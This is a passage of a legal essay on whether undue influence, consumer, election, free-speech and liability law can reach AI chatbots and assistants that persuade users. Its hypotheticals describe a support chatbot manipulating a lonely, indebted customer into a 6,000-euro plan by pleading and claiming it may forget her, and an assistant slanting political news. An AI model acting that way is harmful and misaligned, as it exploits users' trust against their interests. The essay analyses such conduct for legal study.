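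She would then have to show that the purchase calls for an explanation. At 15 euros a month, 6,000 euros would pay for more than 33 years. If she is 50, she would have to keep watching until she is 83 to break even. The purchase looks strange for someone in debt who had recently tried to cancel. A wealthy film lover of 25 who bought the same plan would have an ordinary motive, and the presumption would probably not arise. Nor would it arise if the chatbot had only persuaded the customer to keep paying 15 euros a month.

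If the presumption arises, the firm's best answer would be that she had independent advice. According to the case summary *Niersmans v Pesticcio*, the advice has to be relevant and effective enough to free the person from the influence. In *Pesticcio*, the court set the gift aside even though a solicitor had met the brother several times. A link to a debt advice charity, which she never opened, would hardly free her from the influence.

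A box asking "Are you sure?" would not help the firm much either. Pritler's neighbour asked him the same question without mentioning the amount. The firm would be better placed if an employee had telephoned the customer, compared the price with 33 years of monthly payments, and told her to think about it for a week and talk to someone she trusted. The employee would not be independent, but in *Hammond* the court was prepared to assume that a full enough explanation from the recipient could suffice.

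The contract is voidable, so it remains valid until she chooses to undo it. If she wins, the court rescinds it, and the firm must return her money while she gives up the plan. If she had used the service for ten months, the court might let the firm keep 150 euros for them and order it to repay 5,850. She doesn't have to prove that she would have refused the plan without the chatbot's influence. Under *Hewett*, she only has to show that the abuse of trust was part of the process that led her to agree. This makes causation easier to prove than under most consumer law, where a practice must be likely to change the consumer's decision.

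She can lose the right to rescind if she confirms the contract once she is free of the influence, or if she waits too long, as Miss Allcard did. It may be hard to say when she became free. While she still talks to the chatbot every evening, she could argue that she is under its influence and that the delay should not count against her.

German law has no general doctrine of undue influence, so a customer in Germany would need another legal basis. Max-EuP's *Undue Influence*, an entry in an encyclopedia of European private law, explains that German courts can strike down a family member's guarantee as contrary to good morals. The debt must be grossly out of proportion to the guarantor's means, and the lender must have exploited a special weakness, such as an emotional tie to the borrower.

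### American law and the signs of overpersuasion

American courts often rely on the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law that binds a court only if the court adopts it. Section 177 defines undue influence as unfair persuasion of someone whom the persuader dominates, or whose relationship with the persuader justifies her in assuming that the persuader will not act against her welfare.

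LexPlug's *Russo v. Miller* summarises a case in which Maine's highest court adopted this definition and held that a woman could undo a sale of land. She had a history of psychiatric illness and had sold the land for a grossly inadequate price, without independent advice, after people secretly acting for the buyers persuaded her.

The lifetime plan fits the second situation better than the first. After months of being told that the chatbot cares about her, the customer may well have assumed that it would not work against her interests. The firm would argue that no reasonable adult is justified in making that assumption about a streaming service's support chatbot. A notice that she was talking to an AI would help the firm only a little, because people may expect software to be more impartial than a salesperson.

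California courts also look at how the persuasion took place. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a schoolteacher resigned the day after police arrested him for homosexual activity, which was then a crime. He said that his superintendent and principal came to his flat when he had gone about 40 hours without sleep, and told him to resign at once or face dismissal and publicity. The criminal charges were later dismissed. A trial court dismissed his lawsuit to undo the resignation, but an appeals court allowed it to proceed.

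The law report, reproduced on the history website OutHistory, describes undue influence as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". The court listed seven signs of such persuasion. Not all have to be present, but the persuasion may be excessive if several are.

| Sign in *Odorizzi* | How it might appear in the lifetime plan case |
|---|---|
| Discussing the transaction at an unusual or inappropriate time | The chatbot raises the plan at 2 a.m., when she says she cannot sleep |
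| Completing it in an unusual place | She pays inside a support chat that she had opened for another reason |
| Insisting on finishing at once | The chatbot begs her to buy the plan that night |
| Greatly stressing the bad consequences of delay | It says that it may forget her if she waits |
| Using several persuaders against one person | Usually absent, since she talks to one chatbot |
| The weaker party having no advisers | She lives alone and has told nobody |
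| Saying that there is no time to consult advisers | Present only if the chatbot discourages her from asking anyone |

A chatbot could show most of these signs in one night. But the signs describe a rushed confrontation, and a chatbot doesn't need to rush. If it gently brings up the plan every few days for three months, at ordinary hours and without a deadline, it will show hardly any of them, though its persuasion may be more effective. The English presumption handles such cases better because it depends on the relationship and the result, not on how much pressure anyone applied.

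### If the money goes to a charity

Suppose the chatbot persuades the customer to give the 6,000 euros to an animal charity instead. The charity has never heard of the chatbot, and the streaming firm receives nothing.

The firm's lack of benefit does not defeat her claim. *Naidoo and Another v Naidu and Others*, a summary of an English appeal decided in 2000, reports that the doctrine also covers people who sought no benefit for themselves. The transaction was objectionable because someone had abused a position of trust. *The Law Of Contracts*, an old American treatise by Page, likewise states that the persuader need not gain personally.

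The charity's innocence does not necessarily defeat the claim either, because it gave nothing in return. Under Page's rule, a person can undo a transaction brought about by an outsider's influence if the beneficiary gave no value or knew about the influence. English law has long treated innocent recipients of gifts similarly. Section 177 of the Restatement protects the other party to a contract if it acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the influence, and gave value or materially relied on the transaction. A charity that had used the money to hire a vet it could not otherwise have afforded would therefore have a fair defence, and English law might protect it for a similar reason.

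If she had instead bought a painting for 6,000 euros from a gallery that knew nothing of the chatbot's role, the sale would normally stand, because the gallery gave her something of value. English law makes it harder to claim ignorance in some transactions. Under *Etridge*, a bank that knows a wife is guaranteeing her husband's debts must take reasonable steps to make sure she understands the risk, usually by having a solicitor advise her. A gallery has no comparable reason to suspect that a chatbot sent its customer.

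In the charity variant, the customer sues the charity. Rescission can return her money, but the firm that put the chatbot on its website loses nothing, so it has no reason to make the chatbot safer.

### Whether a chatbot can have undue influence

The analysis so far assumes that a court would apply the doctrine to software. In all the cases above, one person influenced another, and the Restatement's definition refers to "the person exercising the persuasion". Paterson and Bant (2026) note in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* that courts generally apply the doctrine to influence between humans, whereas an AI system is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans define.

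The seriousness of this obstacle depends on the doctrine's purpose. If it exists to correct the misuse of influence, a court has to find someone who misused it, and a chatbot that learned to plead during training does not fit that description well. Who or what exerted the influence matters much less if the doctrine exists to protect people whose consent was not truly independent. *Hammond* supports the second view. The judges quoted a textbook that describes the problem as a lack of independence, and an 1807 judgment in which the question was how the person's intention came about. On that approach, the customer's consent is equally defective whether a salesman or a chatbot spent months winning her trust.

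A court could avoid the question by treating the influence as the firm's own, but it would then have to decide whether trust in the chatbot counts as trust in the firm. A user may be devoted to the chatbot but barely aware of the company behind it, or even dislike the company. The House of Lords has accepted that a bank's relationship with its customers does not normally involve the necessary trust, and the case for finding such trust is weaker for a streaming firm than for a bank.

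Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026), offers a way around this difficulty by arguing that an AI system can create a fiduciary relationship, in which one party owes the other loyalty, through what it says and the trust it cultivates. In his view, the resulting duties fall on the deployer that put the system in front of a vulnerable user, and the deployer should not be able to escape them through its terms of service. Marks would look at how the company markets the system, how the system presents itself in conversation and how users rely on it. He distinguishes systems sold as therapists or advisers from those that users credit with an authority the systems never claimed.

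The streaming firm's chatbot falls between these extremes, because the firm sold it as customer service but the chatbot presented itself as a close friend. The customer also has less to prove than under the claim Marks proposes. She needs to show that trust existed and that the firm kept money it gained through that trust, but not that the firm owed her a general duty of loyalty. Clare Huntington, a family law professor quoted in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, says that people experience relationships with AI companions as real. A court could accept this as evidence of the customer's trust without treating the chatbot as a person.

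A court should probably be willing to take that step when the firm itself received the payment. As under consumer law, it would be odd to let the firm keep the money from a sale the chatbot made while denying responsibility for the conversation that led to it. The charity case is harder because the firm received nothing and the charity had no connection with the chatbot.

### Faraoni's argument and its critics

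Faraoni is more pessimistic about the doctrine. His article *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* (2026) considers whether a contract signed because of AI manipulation is valid in England and Wales, where the AI Act does not apply. His earlier thesis argues in detail that undue influence is of little help, because users often do not notice the system that is manipulating them and so have no relationship with it in the sense the doctrine requires. The relationships that courts have recognised are also between human beings, and most manipulated purchases are too ordinary to call for an explanation.

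He illustrates the problem with a father who cannot sleep. A seller of sleeping pills uses AI to learn that the man buys things when his baby's safety is at stake. The system shows him true news stories about accidents involving tired parents, then an advertisement the day before a long drive with the baby. The father buys the pills at a fair price.

The doctrine of undue influence probably wouldn't help the father, but the customer's situation is different because she knows that she is talking to the chatbot, and the closeness of their conversations gives it influence over her. Faraoni's point about ordinary purchases is too broad if it means that the doctrine never covers them, since only the presumption of undue influence requires a transaction that calls for explanation. If the customer can prove undue influence directly, for example with a transcript full of threats and pleading, she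 does not have to show that the deal was bad for her.

Faraoni also discusses unconscionability, a related doctrine that lets courts undo grossly unfair bargains. It fits unsolicited persuasion even less well, because it requires the stronger party to have exploited the weaker one in a morally culpable way. He therefore proposes that courts consider a person's motive for making a contract, which English law normally ignores, and treat contracts that result from AI manipulation as invalid. His forthcoming book, *Contract Law and Computational Manipulation*, also calls for legislation.

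This reform would protect the father with the sleeping pills, but it would be hard to limit because nearly all advertising tries to give people a motive to buy. *Contract Law and Persuasive Design*, by Tjong Tjin Tai, observes that contract law permits the influence of marketing unless it becomes abusive, and that there is hardly any theory about where the boundary lies.

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, call undue influence the most promising existing framework for curbing dark patterns, which proved strikingly effective in their two large experiments. They concede that this would extend the doctrine, which usually requires a special relationship, to websites dealing with strangers. Hila Keren, reviewing the article for the online journal Jotwell, supports the extension. She argues that courts have reserved the doctrine for extreme vulnerability, although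 everyone is vulnerable to some degree and firms know how to profit from it.

Both sides mainly address manipulation that a business designed. Luguri and Strahilevitz define dark patterns as interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse or manipulate users. Their argument for legal sanctions is weaker when nobody at the company knew what the chatbot was doing. But a long, intimate conversation with a chatbot comes much closer than a web page to the special relationship they found missing.

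### Wills

If the chatbot persuaded the customer to leave her house to the animal charity in her will, her family would find that much harder to challenge than a gift of the house made while she was alive. English courts do not presume undue influence over a will, even if the person who made it trusted the persuader completely, so whoever challenges the will must prove coercion.

The Court of Appeal applied this rule in *Rita Rea v Remo Rea & Ors* (2024). Anna Rea, who was in her eighties and in poor health, had left her house to the daughter who cared for her, and her three sons challenged the will. A judge found that the daughter had exerted undue influence, but the Court of Appeal disagreed and upheld the will. It relied on a nineteenth-century jury direction that a person making a will "may be led but not driven". Persuasion, including appeals to affection, gratitude or pity, is lawful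 unless it overpowers the person's wishes without convincing their judgment.

Most of what companion chatbots do to keep people talking would therefore be lawful if they did it to influence a will. For example, a chatbot could move its user to tears with stories of abandoned dogs, because that is an appeal to pity. The court recognised, however, that coercion does not require violence. Merely talking to someone who is very weak and close to death, and pressing the point, may exhaust them until they agree for the sake of quiet. A chatbot on a bedside tablet could do this for hours, though the family would still have to prove that it happened and that it produced the will.

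### The medication and election cases

The doctrine offers almost no remedy to the man who stopped taking his medicine. He made no contract, gift or will because of the assistant's advice, so a court has nothing to undo. If the assistant had also persuaded him to buy an expensive course of supplements from its provider, he might recover the price. He would need a different claim, such as negligence, to get compensation for his time in hospital, because rescission only reverses a transaction. Courts presume that a doctor has influence over a patient, but that would not help him, because the presumption also applies only to transactions.

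A vote is not a transaction either, so the woman in the election case has no claim. She might have one if the assistant had led her to give the party most of her savings. That gift would call for an explanation, and because the party gave her nothing in return, it could not defend the gift merely by showing that it did not know about the assistant's influence. She would still have to show that she trusted the assistant in the way the doctrine requires, which would be difficult if she had only used it to summarise the news. Her agreement with the party would be enough to explain a donation of 50 euros, even if the assistant had persuaded her to agree.

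## Political persuasion and free speech

The woman in the election case bought nothing, gave nothing away and suffered no injury, so consumer law and the doctrine of undue influence offer her almost no help. Two EU laws require large AI companies to manage the risk of affecting elections, but they protect voters in general and give her no claim of her own. A government controlling what assistants tell voters would also have to respect freedom of speech, which protects political speech especially strongly.

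### Election laws with intent tests

Much of election law applies only when someone acts with a particular purpose. Britain's Representation of the People Act 1983 makes undue influence a crime, separate from the contract doctrine of the same name. The crime covers threats, spiritual pressure and deception about how an election works, but the offender must act for the purpose of swaying someone's vote or interfering with their free choice. California prohibits using a bot to influence a vote, but only if whoever uses it intends to mislead people about its artificial identity. In the woman's case, nobody set out to win her vote, and she knows that she is talking to an AI system.

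Two EU rules could both cover a political party's canvassing chatbot, but probably not a general assistant that happens to favour a party. The regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, covers messages from political actors and other messages "liable and designed" to influence a vote. The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if its provider intends it to influence elections or voters. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, an amendment has postponed the main duties for such systems to December 2027.

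### Harmful manipulation in the Code of Practice

The AI Act also requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, whatever their use, to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks that come with the most powerful models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations).

The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts wrote at the European Commission's request, sets out one way to comply. Its text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four risks that every company following the chapter must examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model enables "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" in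 whole populations or in people with especially important decisions to make. The means can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The Code highlights long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect as particular concerns, and it mentions harm to democratic processes.

The words "strategic" and "targeting" suggest someone with a plan, such as a government using a model to spread propaganda. However, the Code also treats a model's own tendencies as sources of risk, including a tendency to manipulate or deceive people. It requires open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, and it tells providers to consider risks beyond the four it names, such as risks to democratic processes. A provider that takes these provisions seriously should look for a political slant that nobody requested.

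The provider could still argue that such a slant is not a systemic risk. Under the Code, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can also write a one-sided news summary. This argument is not frivolous, but advanced models may be more persuasive and reach far more people.

If a company identifies a systemic risk, it must estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. It must also define in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and release the model only if the risk stays within that level. After release, it must monitor the model and give independent evaluators access to it. The company also sends the AI Office a report that includes a description of how it intends the model to behave, which would make unintended behaviour easier to recognise.

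Companies' early work on this risk has concentrated on misuse. Google DeepMind (2026) has added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework, to track models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs, and has tested Gemini 3 Pro for this risk. Related experiments by Akbulut and colleagues likewise gave the model a position to argue for. Companies are still working out which situations to test, and CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories to the Code of Practice has discussed how to identify them.

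The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that deals with manipulation. Meta refused to sign, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to show this another way.

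The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini, it can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require corrective measures. In serious cases, it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues.

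A provider breaches these duties by managing a risk badly, so careless testing can make it liable even if no voter changes her mind. One slanted summary does not make it liable. The woman can use an online complaint tool described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), but a complaint will not bring her compensation or undo her vote.

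### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the rule on manipulative interfaces, covers only online platforms. Articles 34 and 35 also cover very large search engines. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The threshold for designation is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

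Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a designated service to assess the systemic risks that stem from its design, functioning or use, including negative effects on elections and civic discourse, and Article 35 requires it to reduce those risks. Neither article requires intent, so a slant that came from the training data matters as much as one somebody chose.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its user base, and that the chat function does not always search the web. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the woman had asked ChatGPT to find and summarise the day's news, it would probably have searched the web, and her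 conversation would fall within the part of the service the designation most clearly covers. If she had pasted in three articles and asked for a summary, whether the duties covered her conversation would depend on the "related system" argument.

Such duties suit political persuasion because its effects may be visible only across many conversations. If 1% of those 159.1 million people asked about an election, and a slant in the answers changed one vote in a thousand, about 1,600 votes would change, although hardly any single conversation would look remarkable. OpenAI will have to undergo independent audits, and approved researchers will be able to request data for studies of systemic risks. These researchers could compare how ChatGPT selects and cites sources across thousands of answers, which no individual user can do.

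Like the Code, the law does not make a single act of persuasion unlawful. OpenAI could comply by properly assessing the risk and taking reasonable steps to reduce it, even though some users would still receive one-sided summaries.

### The gap in British law

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute with comparable duties. In December 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, and the law firm AWO published a study of whether existing law protects people from harm by advanced AI assistants. They concluded that the law of England and Wales provides "no meaningful protection" (quoted in MLex, *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds*, 2025).

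In one of the four scenarios in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025), a user talks with an AI companion about many subjects, including politics. The companion gradually reflects and reinforces one ideological position, and the user's views become more intolerant. The other scenarios involve a wellbeing assistant that misses signs that a user's mental health is getting worse, a personal assistant that makes poor purchases and investments, and a legal assistant that gives wrong advice about housing or benefits.

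The study found serious gaps in all four scenarios, some of which concern proof. Data protection law, for example, entitles users to general information about how a company processes their data, but not to an explanation of how an assistant behaved in their case. Users may also have to show that the developer fell below a standard of care that nobody has clearly defined for such new products.

In the political scenario, even a user with a complete transcript and a clear standard of care would have to identify a harm that the law recognises. A change of opinion is not obviously one, and with good reason, since newspapers, friends and campaigners change people's opinions all the time. Smakman replies that a commercial product can now do this at scale, in personalised conversations, after learning what each user believes. That is a reasonable argument for supervising such products, but a weaker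 one for letting everyone who changes their mind claim damages.

This kind of slant is plausible. Before the October 2025 elections, the Dutch data protection authority warned voters against using chatbots to choose a candidate, calling the advice "unreliable and clearly biased". Those voters would have asked for advice, unlike the woman in the election case.

Planned reforms in Britain might not help her either. *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (Rei-Anderson, 2026) describes a government plan to bring chatbots clearly within the Act after people used Grok to create sexual images without consent. But the Act mainly deals with illegal content and the protection of children. Arguments for a lawful political party are legal, and the Act does not restrict them for adults. The Ada Lovelace Institute intends to develop its own proposals, according to the law firm Wiggin.

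### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

From November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich deliberately and covertly used AI to try to persuade people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. They posted more than 1,700 AI-generated comments. Some were written as if by invented people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers used a second model to guess the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts, so that the first model could tailor its argument.

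The forum's members had asked for counterarguments from people, and its rules prohibited undisclosed AI-generated comments. The researchers said that disclosure would have made the study unrealistic and that they had checked every comment before posting it. They reported in a draft paper that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did.

The forum's moderators complained to the university, whose ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher. The moderators then made the experiment public in April 2025, and the team later decided not to publish its results. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced formal legal demands. No lawsuit or court ruling seems to have followed.

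The consequences came from research ethics and the forum's rules, and Reddit's strongest legal argument was probably that the researchers had broken its terms of use. No authority appears to have treated the persuasion itself as unlawful, even though it was deliberate, covert and based on false identities. The persuasion in the election case was none of these, so a court would have even less reason to treat it as unlawful without a new law.

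### Whether the First Amendment protects a model's output

An American law against political persuasion by AI systems would have to comply with the First Amendment, which restricts governments, not companies. A provider may therefore remove a political slant from its own assistant. A state that fined the provider for the slant, or ordered it to make the assistant neutral, would raise a constitutional dispute.

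The law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist and lawyer Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally protects what a model writes. They accept that AI programs have no constitutional rights. They base the protection partly on the rights of the companies that create the programs and, more importantly, on users' rights to receive information and to use AI systems in composing their own speech.

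Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that when a model produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. In his view, the model has no rights, the company is not conveying the message because it does not know what the model will say, and a user who asks a question is not the author of the answer. He accepts that restricting outputs can interfere with people's ability to listen and speak, and thinks outputs should get some protection for that reason, but less than speech itself receives.

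The main question is whether free speech protection requires a speaker who means what is said. In the election case, it would be awkward for the company to claim to be that speaker, because it would have to present the party's arguments as its own expression while avoiding liability by stressing that it never wanted its assistant to favour a party. It could compare itself to a newspaper that prints columnists it disagrees with, but an editor chooses to print each column, and nobody at the company chose these arguments.

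Some judges have questioned whether the First Amendment protects AI output. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about which posts to display as protected expression. Justice Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that the answer might differ if a company left those choices to an AI system, because a human might not have made an expressive choice. In 2025, a federal judge in *Garcia*, a case about a Character.AI chatbot, declined at an early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

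The argument from users' rights does not need a human author. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the rights of the American recipients rather than those of the foreign senders. By that reasoning, people may have a right to read an assistant's political arguments even if nobody intended them.

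However, the woman in the election case did not ask for those arguments. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Court upheld a law that let householders stop unwanted mailings, and held that nobody has a right to press even good ideas on an unwilling recipient. A law that let users switch off political advocacy would therefore be much easier to defend than one that banned it for everyone, including people who want to discuss politics with a chatbot.

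A lack of human intent weakens the company's claim to free speech protection much more than it weakens users' claims. If a court does protect the output, the lack of intent can help the company. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), for example, a state can punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. A company that never wanted its chatbot to incite anyone would have a strong defence under that test.

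### Commercial and political speech

The First Amendment gives commercial speech, such as advertising, less protection than political speech. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), a state may ban commercial speech that is misleading. It may restrict truthful commercial speech if the restriction directly advances a substantial public interest and is no more extensive than necessary. A law that singles out political speech because of its content usually has to meet a stricter test, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

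A support chatbot's message urging a customer to keep a subscription concerns a sale, so a court would probably treat it as commercial speech, if it considered the message speech at all. The arguments in the election case are political, and charging a monthly fee for the assistant does not make them commercial, just as charging for a newspaper does not make its editorials commercial. Nor would the arguments lose protection merely because they were false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and rejected the idea that false statements are unprotected in general.

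A state would also struggle to require political balance. In *Moody*, the majority held that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own view of the right balance. That objection is much weaker for AI output if Salib is right, but a law that set how much space assistants must give each party would probably fail if Volokh, Lemley and Henderson are right.

The deception claim under American consumer law is the strongest constitutionally because it targets what the company tells its customers. If a provider advertises its news summaries as neutral, the advertisement is commercial speech, and a state can act against it if it is misleading.

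Even risk assessments could face a challenge in the United States. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online companies report on whether their services could expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce the risk. The court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it compelled companies to express opinions about content. A duty to report on political persuasion, like the one in the Digital Services Act, might face the same objection. A narrower duty to measure whether an assistant behaves as its provider claims would have a better chance of surviving a challenge.

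### Free speech in Europe

European law also protects political speech strongly, but lets governments restrict it more often. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information. A government may limit this freedom if the limit is set out in law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary in a democratic society. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains similar protection.

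European and US courts differ most clearly on political advertising. In *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights voted nine to eight to uphold Britain's ban on paid political advertisements on television and radio. The majority accepted that a ban could keep wealthy groups from dominating public debate through an especially influential medium. The US Supreme Court largely rejected similar reasoning in *Citizens United* (2010), when it struck down limits on companies' independent spending on elections.

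A European government could make a similar argument about AI assistants, since a few companies provide the most popular ones and millions of people consult them. It could also rely on people's freedom to form opinions. In 2019, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers warned in a non-binding declaration that personalised persuasion by algorithms could affect people's ability to form opinions and decide independently. The European Court of Human Rights does not seem to have decided yet whether a chatbot's output counts as expression and, if so, whose expression it is.

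Even so, the necessity requirement favours risk management over penalties for particular messages. Articles 34 and 35 leave an assistant free to discuss politics but require its provider to look for harmful patterns. A fine for a single summary that favoured one party would be much harder to justify, especially if every statement in it was true. An authority would have to explain why testing and correcting the assistant was not enough, and why a newspaper could lawfully print the same summary.

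## Who is liable

At least three companies may have contributed to the plea in the subscription case. One trained a general-purpose model, another fine-tuned it (trained it further for a particular use) and sold it as a support chatbot, and the streaming firm put that chatbot on its website. None of them wanted the plea, and each can blame the other two.

Who is liable depends on the legal basis of the claim. The AI Act gives each company duties according to its role. A customer given false information usually has a claim against the business she dealt with. An injured person may be able to sue for negligence, under American product liability law, or under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, none of which requires proof that anyone meant to persuade.

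### Duties under the AI Act

Both providers and deployers can breach the AI Act's bans on manipulation, but most of the Act's other duties apply to only one of the two. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it for companies that build on it, and the provider of a chatbot must make sure people know they are talking to an AI system. The deployer of an ordinary support chatbot has few other duties, because most duties for deployers concern high-risk systems.

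A company can become a provider without training a model. Many businesses do so by having a chatbot built on someone else's model and running it under their own name.

| What the streaming firm does | Its role under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Uses a finished chatbot that another company sells under that company's name | Deployer |
| Has a chatbot built on another company's model and runs it under its own name | Provider and deployer of the chatbot |
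| Also fine-tunes the model slightly | The same |
| Retrains the model with more than a third of the original computing power | Also provider of the modified model |

The one-third threshold comes from guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025. A firm that modifies a model originally trained with 10²⁵ operations would become the provider of the modified model only if it used more than about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than a company needs to adapt a model for customer service. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Williams and colleagues made a well-behaved model manipulative with a few rounds of training on user feedback. A firm that did the same by accident would be responsible for its chatbot but not for the model.

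Under Article 25, a deployer can also become the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on such a system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer would do the last of these if it used a general assistant to rank job applicants. The original provider would then no longer count as that system's provider, though it would normally have to cooperate with the new provider. None of the three hypothetical cases involves a change like this.

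The Act lets authorities fine companies but gives injured people no right to compensation. For that, they need other law.

### Why a deployer answers for its chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. This was wrong, as another page of the website showed, and the airline refused to refund the difference. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

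In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the website against another. He received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

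His claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a false or misleading statement, a lack of care and reasonable reliance on the statement, but no intention to deceive. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is persuasive because the deployer chooses the chatbot, benefits from it and can switch it off, while the customer often cannot tell who built it. Baker McKenzie warns companies that a chatbot's mistakes, such as invented discounts or policies, can create real obligations.

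*Moffatt* helps less when a chatbot only pleads, because a plea is not a false statement. The customer in the subscription case would need another rule that makes the plea unlawful, such as the European ban on aggressive practices. She could then cite *Moffatt* if the firm tried to blame the chatbot.

### How contracts move the cost

A deployer that has compensated its customers may try to recover the money from its supplier. Whether it succeeds depends mainly on their contract. The contract may include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another company's losses from certain claims, or a liability cap, which limits what one company can recover from the other.

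Suppose the streaming firm pays 60,000 euros a year for its chatbot, under a contract that caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. If the firm has to refund 1 million euros to customers, it can recover at most 60,000 euros from the supplier, even if the supplier's training caused the pleading. If the firm has also promised to indemnify the supplier against claims from the firm's customers, it could have to pay those claims too.

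The contract does not bind the customer, who never signed it, so she can still bring any claim the law gives her against either company. The law also limits the companies' terms of service with their own users. In the United Kingdom, for example, a business cannot use its terms to exclude liability to a consumer for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

Liability caps can leave most of the cost with a company that cannot retrain the model. The streaming firm can still read transcripts, filter replies and provide a cancel button that does not involve the chatbot. To do more, it would need contract terms requiring the supplier to share its test results, warn of model changes and fix problems quickly.

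### Negligence

A claim for negligence usually requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and an injury caused by that failure. It is normally enough that a reasonable company would have foreseen that kind of harm and taken precautions against it, even if the company did not foresee the exact message its chatbot would write.

American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. A company is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

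*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose an assistant with 5 million users puts ten of them in hospital each year by giving unsolicited medical advice, and each stay costs 30,000 euros. Testing long conversations and fixing the problems would cost 100,000 euros and prevent six of the ten stays, avoiding losses of 180,000 euros. A provider that skipped this precaution would therefore be careless, even though it never wanted its assistant to discuss medicine. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but they often make the same comparison informally.

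Companies can also deny that they had a duty to the person who was hurt. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports on a woman's lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI replied that it had no way of knowing about the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. The provider in the medication case would find this defence harder to use, because the injured man was its user and no one else's crime came between the advice and his injury.

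Negligence law mainly protects people from physical injury and property damage. It seldom compensates someone who has only lost money, with exceptions such as the negligent misrepresentation in *Moffatt*. The customer would therefore find it hard to recover the subscription payments through a negligence claim, and the woman in the election case has suffered no loss that negligence law recognises.

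### Risky agents without intentions

A negligence claim compares the company's conduct with that of a reasonable company. Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would also judge what AI systems do by objective standards. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), they argue that laws requiring intent leave a gap when software does people's work, because the software has no intentions and the people behind it may not have intended the result.

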